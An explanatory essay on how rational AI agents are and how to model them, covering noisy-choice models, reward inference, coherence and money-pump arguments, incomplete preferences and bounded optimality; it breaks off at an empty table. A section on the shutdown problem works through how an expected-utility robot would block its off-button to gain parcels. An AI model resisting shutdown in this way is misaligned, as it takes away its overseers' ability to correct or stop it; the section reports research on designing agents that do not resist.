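People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Someone who sees a friend lose at chess assumes that the friend was trying to win. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They don't think these assumptions can be deduced from behaviour alone, so anyone building a machine to infer human preferences has to supply some. They are hopeful that a few would be enough.

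A machine whose objective nobody knows can be read in the same three ways. Specifying the objective removes the ambiguity, at least about how well the machine pursues that objective. The designer fixes R and measures how much of it the machine obtains, which makes a robot that minimises deliveries easy to identify. This is why Bowling and colleagues could say how far Cepheus was from perfect play. The designer has to check the score itself, not only how well the objective predicts the machine's actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of predictive accuracy for a known utility function, such as +1 for obtaining a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese can score as highly on this measure as one that reliably gets it, because neither behaviour is likely to happen by accident.

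### Measuring mistakes

Real agents are neither perfect maximisers nor perfect minimisers, so researchers need a model of an agent that mostly gets things right. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. An agent chooses action *a* with a probability that increases with its utility:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × U(*a*))

At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β rises it picks the best action more and more reliably, and perfect rationality is the limit as β goes to infinity. When there are two options, the probability of choosing the better one is

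P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference between their utilities.

Suppose an agent picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. A β of 1 and a reward gap of 1 would produce this rate, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. So would a β of 0.1 and a gap of 10, because the formula depends only on the product of the two. An agent with a mild preference and fairly steady judgement therefore behaves exactly like one with a strong preference and poor judgement. Pitis (2026) makes the general point in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

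The robot's designer knows the gap in value between its options. The short aisle is better by 1.4 parcels, so if the robot takes it 73 per cent of the time, β is 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71 per parcel. Its mistakes lose about 0.38 parcels an hour. Any rate between 50 and 100 per cent would give some positive β, so testing the model requires another choice with a known gap. If two other aisles differ by 2.8 parcels, the same β predicts that the robot will pick the better one 88 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent would count against the model. An economist studying a human shopper could always explain the 60 per cent by saying that the gap was smaller than it looked.

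How rational the robot appears still depends on the choice of objective. On the manager's scale, the short aisle is worth 0.8 and the long aisle 0.9, so the same robot picks the worse option 73 per cent of the time. Its β is then −10, and it looks less rational than an agent choosing at random.

Within one task and one objective, β is a reasonable measure of how rational an agent is. Pitis proves that, in a standard class of tasks, an agent's expected return never falls as β rises. Comparing values of β across tasks is riskier because they depend on the unit of utility. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports that behavioural studies put β between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. In its own setting, where a typical user's value is about half a cent, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 when utility is measured in dollars, even though the users are no more rational.

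The model also handles near-duplicates badly. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases together receive about 91 per cent and the other response about 9 per cent. This split is sensible only if the ten paraphrases count as separate options.

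*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) measured the equivalent of β for a language model on a task with known answers. In each of 400 scenarios, the model was given the colour of a ball and had to infer which of two boxes it had come from. A language model's operator can set its temperature, which controls how random its output is. The estimate was close to infinity at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. So a machine's measured rationality can depend on a setting its operator chose. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that its own results come from a single temperature and therefore mix the models' preferences with the way their providers generate text.

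Apparent noise may also come from the observer's ignorance. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal agent almost never needs to choose at random, so economists usually assume that people who seem to do so are responding to something economists can't see. Suppose the robot has a camera that shows whether a pallet is blocking the short aisle. The robot takes the short aisle when it is clear, which is 80 per cent of the time, and the long aisle otherwise. This is perfectly rational, but an observer who doesn't know about the camera would conclude that the robot makes a mistake in one hour out of five and would put β at about 1. To measure how well an agent chooses, the observer needs to know both the agent's objective and what information it has.

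Mistakes can make an agent's preferences easier to infer. A robot that always takes the short aisle shows that it prefers that aisle, but not by how much. If it sometimes takes the long aisle by mistake, and does so less often when more is at stake, an observer can infer how much more it values the short one. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes fully deterministic experts from its method. A designer who already knows the reward doesn't need to infer it, so she loses nothing when her robot stops making mistakes.

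### When the assumed model of a person is wrong

Inferring a person's reward requires an assumption about how the person chooses, and every such assumption is partly wrong. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong value of β, which only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change the ranking of possible behaviours. Assuming perfect rationality is much riskier. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the ranking stays correct under many kinds of error if the inference uses the noisy-choice model, but under none if it assumes perfect optimality.

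Mistakes about what the person could see or do are more serious. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because he had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that he likes flashy packaging. At the extreme, a robot with the wrong idea of a person's options can infer the opposite of what they want.

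*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm done by irrationality with the harm done by misunderstanding it. In one example, a short-sighted person in a simple grid world looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a much larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one. When the observer knew the kind of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes improved inference and sometimes made it worse. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality worsened inference by far more than any of these differences.

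Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that tiny errors can ruin the inference. If an observer is very slightly wrong about a person's discount rate, which is how much less the person values a reward for each step of delay, the points for entering and leaving the charging station no longer cancel exactly. The difference is tiny if the amounts are five points, but they could be five million. The observer may therefore be unable to distinguish two reward functions that rank behaviours very differently. A small error about how actions change the world has the same effect. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all behaviours alike. No error of either kind is small enough to guarantee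 a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed cases in which a tiny error in the model of a person leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but these cases required biases at exactly the actions the observer saw. They proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person under one condition. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises must not become attractive again as that reward rises further.

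Their experiments fit this result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play had to infer where they were trying to land. The program's error shrank steadily as Hong and colleagues made the assumed player more like the real ones.

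Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function best fits the data, which is false in most real cases. This probably explains much of the disagreement. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the pad, so the reward could not include enormous rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. The more an observer already knows about what someone wants, the less it matters that the model of their mistakes is wrong. In the extreme case, a designer with a fully specified objective has no reward left to infer.

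Perfect rationality is harder to test in language models, because nobody has written down a utility function that describes their choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that treating these models as perfect maximisers risks mistaking their reasoning errors for preferences. They had language models play three games in which private and common interests conflict. They then jointly estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and several ways in which it might choose badly, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating its last action. This predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies, because Abels and colleagues had to assume a list of possible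 preferences and mistakes.

### What the designer still does not know

*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a symmetry between an agent's goal, its behaviour and its world model, which is the agent's beliefs, explicit or implied, about how its actions affect outcomes. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. A designer knows the goal and the behaviour but can only try to infer the world model, which limits what she can predict.

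*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well a designer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment under favourable assumptions. The designer knows the agent's utility function, the agent maximises expected utility perfectly, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in its training environment. She can therefore predict what it will do in that environment.

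Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximize the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have. The first entry in each cell shows whether the patient recovers under treatment 0, and the second shows whether they recover under treatment 1.

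| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Recovery rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, so no amount of training data could distinguish them, and an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, because it expects 80 per cent of patients to recover with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. An AI with model B would switch to treatment 0, because it expects 80 per cent to recover with treatment 0 and 40 per cent with treatment 1. The models disagree only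 about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was always 0 during training, so nobody has seen what happens to them when it is 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision in new conditions like these exactly when some alternative's worst possible result is better than the decision's best possible result, counting only results consistent with the training data. In the example, 40 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 during training. Treatment 1 cured all of them, so it is certain to cure at least 40 per cent of patients who take the drug. Treatment 0 cured half of them, so it is certain to cure at least 20 per cent, but it could cure up to 80 per cent if it works for all of the remaining 60 per cent. The observer therefore can't rule out treatment 0, and can't rule out treatment 1 either, because it might cure everyone.

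For a choice like this one, the condition is that one treatment's lead among the cases already seen in the new conditions, as a share of all patients, must be larger than the share of cases not seen in them. Here the lead is 20 percentage points and the unseen share is 60 per cent, so the condition isn't met. If nine patients in ten had already had a blood pressure of 1, a lead of more than 10 points would have been enough. An observer can therefore predict an optimal agent fairly well only when the new conditions were common in training. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can't rule anything out.

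The results hold in a weaker form when the agent is less than ideal. If it only approximately maximises utility, the lead has to be larger by a fixed margin. If it has learned its own notion of health, which matches the intended one only most of the time, the observer can still draw weaker conclusions. But if nothing connects the two notions, the observer cannot infer anything from the agent's behaviour about what it will do in new conditions.

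The best remedy is to test the agent in more environments, which designers can do much more easily with machines than economists can with people. Suppose the warehouse designer gradually raises the long aisle's guaranteed yield until the robot switches to it. If the robot maximises parcels, switching at 8.4 means that it puts the chance of a pallet in the short aisle at 20 per cent, while switching at 7 means that it puts the chance at 37.5 per cent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a general version of this technique, which recovers exactly what an agent believes about everything that affects its utility, provided the agent always chooses optimally as the designer changes the environment.

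But this method infers the robot's beliefs by assuming that it is rational, whereas an observer measuring β has to know those beliefs already. If the robot switches at the wrong point, it may be wrong about the odds or it may be choosing badly, and the designer can't tell which from this one observation. To tell, the designer would have to control what the robot knows, for instance by letting it use the same aisles until it has had ample chance to learn how often pallets block them.

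## The case that capable agents will be driven towards expected utility

The warehouse designer can compare her robot's behaviour with an objective she wrote herself. Omohundro and Yudkowsky thought that people could also predict something about very capable agents without knowing whether their goals came from an engineer, a training process or an accident. They argued that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that capable agents will avoid doing this and so will act as if they maximised expected utility.

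Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove its own irrationalities until it resembled the rational agent of economics, whether it was built from a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning step by step in the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starting with a customer who has circular preferences about pizza toppings.

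### How inconsistent preferences lose money

Suppose a scheduling program holds a loading bay for its owner and can swap it for another. It prefers the north bay to the east bay, the east bay to the south bay, and the south bay to the north bay. It would pay up to $2 to swap a bay for one it prefers. It starts with the south bay and $100. A dealer controls the other two bays and charges $1 a swap.

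| Trade | Program gives up | Program receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South bay and $1 | East bay | $99 |
| 2 | East bay and $1 | North bay | $98 |
| 3 | North bay and $1 | South bay | $97 |

The program prefers the result of each of these trades to what it had before, yet it ends up back where it started with $3 less. After 33 rounds it has a dollar left. It could have kept the south bay and its $100 by refusing to trade, so decision theorists would call its strategy dominated, meaning that another strategy does better on at least one of the program's criteria and worse on none. No utility function fits its preferences, because three numbers can't be arranged in a circle so that each is larger than the next. Any consistent ranking of the bays would stop the losses, and the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another.

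An agent can lose even without a dealer. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. By cancelling the transplant and buying the machine, he could save two more people and have $900,000 left over. In general, if no single price per life fits his decisions, he could save more people with the same money, except when an option is too large for what remains of his budget. An administrator who saves as many people as he can will therefore behave as if he had put a price on a life.

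An agent can lose just as much through inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails will give up an apple for a ticket that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails. They value the ticket at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but it always returns 0.8.

Yudkowsky also constructs a money pump against people with preferences like those in Allais's paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. He shows them a switch set to A and tells them he will toss a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A, and gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives a 45 per cent chance of $5 million,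 so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back to A.

Grace lists three ways losses like these could make agents more coherent, meaning closer to satisfying the axioms. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Bales agrees that all this will have some effect. He expects people to work hard at making AIs competent, to keep only the most capable ones, and to use AI to speed up the work.

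### Whether the losses are big enough to matter

Bales splits the argument into three premises: that a money pump exists for violations of every axiom, that advanced AIs will not be open to money pumps, and that knowing this would help predict their behaviour. He rejects all three. He rejects the third because any behaviour maximises some utility function, unless we restrict which functions count. His objections to the first two have more to do with how agents actually incur losses.

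Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of such suffering, and would pay the same to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller amount. The AI gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though the trade may look foolish. It is not an easy target for swindlers either. If a swindler offers it infinite value for £100, it can ask whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere, given that he is probably lying.

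This is a gap in the argument, but not a very damaging one. Bales suggests that a modeller could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a more general theory without it. His doubts about the second premise are more serious, because they apply even to axioms that agents can be money-pumped for violating.

An agent gains nothing from immunity to a swindle that nobody will attempt. To exploit the scheduling program, the dealer had to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and control two loading bays. Most real-life exploitation works differently. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and employers use their economic power. An agent that satisfied every axiom would still be open to all of these. But Bales's point answers the dealer example better than the hospital one. The administrator wastes lives without anyone exploiting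 him, because he pays different prices for the same thing. Incoherence can therefore do harm in ordinary work, and how much harm it does depends on the work.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Engineers who spend their time making an AI's preferences consistent could have spent it teaching the AI about finance, which might protect it better. Exact maximisation usually takes too much computing, and using an approximation or a cruder description of the world makes an agent less accurate. When an AI trains a coherent successor, the successor may also pay for something the original AI considers worse. Suppose the scheduling program builds a successor that ranks north above east and east above south. The successor will pay to move from the south bay to the north bay, but the original program prefers south to north.

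Bales cites company boards as evidence that decision-makers can succeed despite this kind of inconsistency. Companies compete hard, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank sites for a new warehouse as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Rail yard | Port | Airport |
| Bob | Port | Airport | Rail yard |
| Carol | Airport | Rail yard | Port |

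Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose the port over the airport. Bob and Carol choose the airport over the rail yard, and Alice and Carol choose the rail yard over the port. Each director has consistent preferences, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Democracies can have the same problem when one government replaces another. Bales concludes that this exploitability must do little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. He also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options, and may find it harder to keep so many preferences consistent.

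None of this is strong evidence about machines, as Bales accepts. Also, unlike a naive trading program, a board can protect itself simply by refusing to reopen a decision it has already made.

### Preferences with gaps in them

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses that kind of memory to make a more fundamental objection. He denies that violating the axioms has to expose an agent to loss, whereas Bales doubts that capable agents will bother to satisfy them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written under the name EJT, Thornley examined the theorems that AI researchers usually cite and found none which proves that every agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, has nothing to do with losses. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky believes is the real argument for multiplying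 utilities by probabilities, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Several readers complained that this was a quarrel over the word "theorem", since every theorem has conditions. But the disputed condition, completeness, is an important one. Thornley argues that it isn't automatically satisfied, even if preferences are only dispositions to choose, because an agent may lack a preference between two options in either of two ways, and its choices can reveal which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

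The standard money pump against such an agent goes as follows. Suppose the warehouse robot can spend an hour delivering parcels or mapping a new storeroom. It prefers delivering ten parcels to delivering nine, but it has no preference between mapping and delivering either number of parcels. It starts with a ten-parcel job. Someone offers to swap this for the mapping job, and then to swap the mapping job for a nine-parcel job. The robot's preferences rule out neither swap, so it may end up delivering nine parcels when it could have delivered ten.

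Thornley's remedy is a rule: after turning down an option, never choose anything worse than that option.

| What the robot does | What it ends up with | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first job | Ten parcels | Yes |
| Swaps once | The map | Yes |
| Swaps twice | Nine parcels | No, because it turned down ten |

Under this rule the robot never accepts a sure loss, but its preferences still have a gap, so no utility function represents them. The rule also never makes the robot act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and that the robot knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the robot turned down A, and the rule now forbids B, which is worse than A, and leaves only C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Both options at the second stage would then be worse than A, and a robot that had thought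 ahead would have kept A.

One reader found a case in which the original rule leads to a bad choice. Suppose the robot turns down a certain seven parcels and takes the short aisle in the hope of ten, but a pallet in the aisle leaves it with two. Someone then offers it six. The rule forbids it to accept because six is worse than the seven it turned down, even though six is much better than two. Thornley amended the rule so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

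The dispute over completeness affects the other axioms too. The most extensive defence of the axioms is a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which Thornley credits with a money-pump argument for each of the four. Bales does not count the argument for continuity as a money pump, since it involves no sure loss. But Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape them. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position with formal theorems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also supports it, and adds that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality, and ask only that someone could fill in the gaps without contradiction.

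### Replies to Thornley

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose of predicting behaviour. He doesn't develop the point, but one of Thornley's readers suggested a plausible reason. A robot that gives up ten parcels for the map, and then refuses to give up the map for nine, behaves like a robot that values the map at least as much as ten parcels. The more choices it makes, the more comparisons the rule settles. Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the robot would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

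So the disagreement is partly about when the observer models the robot. Someone who fits a utility function to it after years of choices may predict it well. At the start, nobody could have known which function would fit, because two identical robots might have made different first choices and then stuck to them.

Another reply is that agents will close the gaps themselves. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of smaller agents that each have a veto. One might care about parcels and the other about maps, and the group has a gap wherever they disagree. But both could gain from a contract made in advance. The map agent might agree to give up a small map for many parcels if the parcel agent agrees to give up a few parcels for a large map. With enough such contracts, the group would behave like one agent with complete preferences.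 Petersen rejects their further claim that an agent that leaves its gaps open must follow dominated strategies. Even if he is right, an agent might still find the contracts worth making.

Thornley originally assumed that agents know which offers are coming, but he now doubts that this is a reasonable assumption when predicting advanced AIs. Suppose the scheduling program prefers the north bay to the east bay and the east bay to the south bay, but has a gap between north and south. Offered north or south, it picks south. It then pays $1 to move to the east bay and another $1 to move to the north bay, which it could have had for free. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken the north bay immediately. Since advanced AIs may lack such knowledge, Thornley concedes that they may have reason to make their preferences transitive, but he does not concede the same for completeness.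 An agent with complete preferences can also do badly when an offer surprises it, and the fault then lies in its beliefs rather than its preferences.

Incomplete preferences also cause difficulties with risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers a principle that sounds hard to deny: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. When the range of options is rich enough, an agent with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom. So a designer who gives up completeness may have to give up one of these as well.

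### A pressure of unknown strength

Many of these writers could accept the weaker claim that losses push agents towards coherence without necessarily making them fully coherent. Grace defends this claim against Shah's argument that coherence rules out no behaviour and so predicts none. She replies that a consideration can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also thinks Shah pays too little attention to what goes on inside an agent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other deadlocked over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but most people would expect the second to move once the argument is over. An agent with conflicting preferences likewise has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

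Grace also guesses how an agent will change as it becomes coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives who each undo the last one's work. She therefore expects more coherent agents to look more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

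Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), of which she is the main author, gives roughly four conditions that an agent must meet before it will reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Its makers could also reform it under similar conditions. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make Allais's choices, though Grace warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer.

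Bales gives a more specific version of the weaker claim, in which an AI might come close to maximising expected utility in the situations it meets most often, or in those where people are likely to exploit it, and be less consistent elsewhere. Yudkowsky's own position is fairly close to this. He says that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, and he recommends expected utility as a default description that a capable AI would fit at least approximately, "if we couldn't see it visibly running around in circles". He applies this description to very powerful machines partly because people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much cleverer than they are, so it will look coherent to them whether or not it is.

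The weaker claim is plausible, but it supports fewer predictions. It gives good reason to expect that a commercial trading program will not keep paying for long to make trades that only return it to its starting position. It gives much less reason to expect consistent choices in a rare emergency, where the program has had neither practice nor competition.

### Building agents with gaps on purpose

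If an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid sure losses, designers can decide whether to make its preferences complete. Thornley wants them to leave some gaps so that people can switch the agent off. Suppose somebody may press a button that shuts a robot down, and the robot can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley proved a theorem about such cases under six conditions, including that the robot doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Under these conditions, the robot will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

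A designer who wants the robot to leave the button alone therefore needs it to have no preference either way. Indifference is too fragile, because slightly improving one option would turn it into a preference. A gap in the robot's preferences can survive such an improvement, so *The shutdown problem* proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) later specified where the gaps should be. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down.

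Suppose the robot delivers 10 parcels in a short day and 30 in a full one, and each is equally likely. Blocking the button would take time that costs it one parcel, but would raise the chance of a full day to 90 per cent. An ordinary maximiser of parcels would compare:

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20
- block the button: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27

An ordinary expected utility maximiser would block the button. Thornley's robot compares short days only with short days and full days only with full days. Blocking gives it 9 parcels instead of 10 on a short day and 29 instead of 30 on a full day, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of day is. The expected utility model therefore still describes most of what the robot does, and fails only in predicting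 that it will block the button, which the designer wanted to prevent.

Training such an agent needs an unusual reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reduce an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent then does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can within whichever length it gets. They measure two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

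Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent ends up with length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer nine times in ten scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, compared with the best it could have done in a trajectory of that length.

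Their test environments include gridworlds, simple mazes where an agent collects coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned large language models with the same kind of reward, and found that both kinds of agent generalised to being neutral and useful. This is evidence that ordinary training methods can produce the pattern of choice Thornley wants, but it is weaker evidence about shutdown itself, because an agent that picks game lengths at random has not had to choose whether to resist a person who wants to turn it off. A critic of Thornley's earlier proposal also worried that, under the memory rule, an agent that has settled on a plan in which it keeps running might afterwards protect that plan as if it had preferred it all along.

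Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a longer game offers ten. An ordinary agent presses the button that extends the game and collects ten. A perfectly neutral agent plays each length half the time and averages 5.5, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. If the longer game offered a hundred coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary, because a request to shut down gives an agent new information. An agent that cares about what people want may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

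*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that designers should drop continuity as well as completeness, by using utilities on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A designer could then rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any number of parcels. Nobody has a money pump against agents that violate continuity, so dropping it would not expose the robot to any known sure loss. However, the robot would give up any number of parcels to avoid even the smallest chance of disobeying.

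## The case for judging an agent against its computing limits

An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still take a century to choose an aisle. Nobody disputes that real agents have limited time and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which is about people, says the controversy is over whether these limits should shape theories of rationality.

The economist Herbert Simon, the statistician I. J. Good and the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell all thought that an agent should be judged against its computing limits. In their view, perfect rationality is the wrong standard for any real machine because it compares the machine with something nobody could build.

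Simon wanted economists to study systems for which "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival". His alternative to perfect rationality was satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and stops searching once it finds an option that reaches it. A satisficing warehouse robot might take the first route that it expects to yield seven parcels. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should take into account the resources its own thinking uses. In 1987, Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of limited computation on the problems an agent can expect to meet. Russell and Subramanian turned these ideas into a precise definition.

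### Four standards for a chess program

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four things that people might mean by a rational machine. Chess shows how far apart they are.

| Standard | What the agent must do | A chess program that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant | Would play the best move without needing time to find it |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking | Would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
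| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best combination of calculations and action | Would examine exactly the positions that were worth the time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that its machine can run | Would score more points on average than any other program on the same computer |

AI theorists had mostly studied calculative rationality, hoping that faster methods would later bring their programs close to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspected this was a bad starting point, though they admitted they had no proof. A program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it loses timed games because its search takes no account of the clock.

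Metalevel rationality accounts for limited time by treating each calculation as an action that uses some of it. Good's proposal was of this kind. But in chess, deciding which positions to examine also takes time, and can be harder than choosing a move. Simple versions are still useful, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program searches.

Bounded optimality avoids the problem by applying to programs, which are what designers actually choose. In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

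*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where the maximum is over every program *l* that the machine *M* can run. *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability, and V is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in them. The cost of thinking needs no separate term in this formula. If a program thinks for too long, the world moves on, and its score falls.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one of them must have the best average result under tournament rules. So some program meets this standard on any machine, however weak.

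The program need not plan or contain a utility function, so its workings may not look rational. Russell and Subramanian found a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

### The best program for sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian illustrated their definition with an automated mail sorter. A camera reads the postcode on each letter, and the machine has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A more accurate reading takes longer. Suppose that the sorter has three recognition rules:

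- a quick rule that takes 2 seconds and is right 20 per cent of the time
- a medium rule that takes 5 seconds and is right 50 per cent of the time
- a slow rule that takes 7 seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time

The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following ten seconds. When it arrives, the sorter uses the answer from the most accurate rule it has finished. The sorter scores 1 for a correct bin and 0 otherwise.

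| Program | Expected score per letter |
|---|---|
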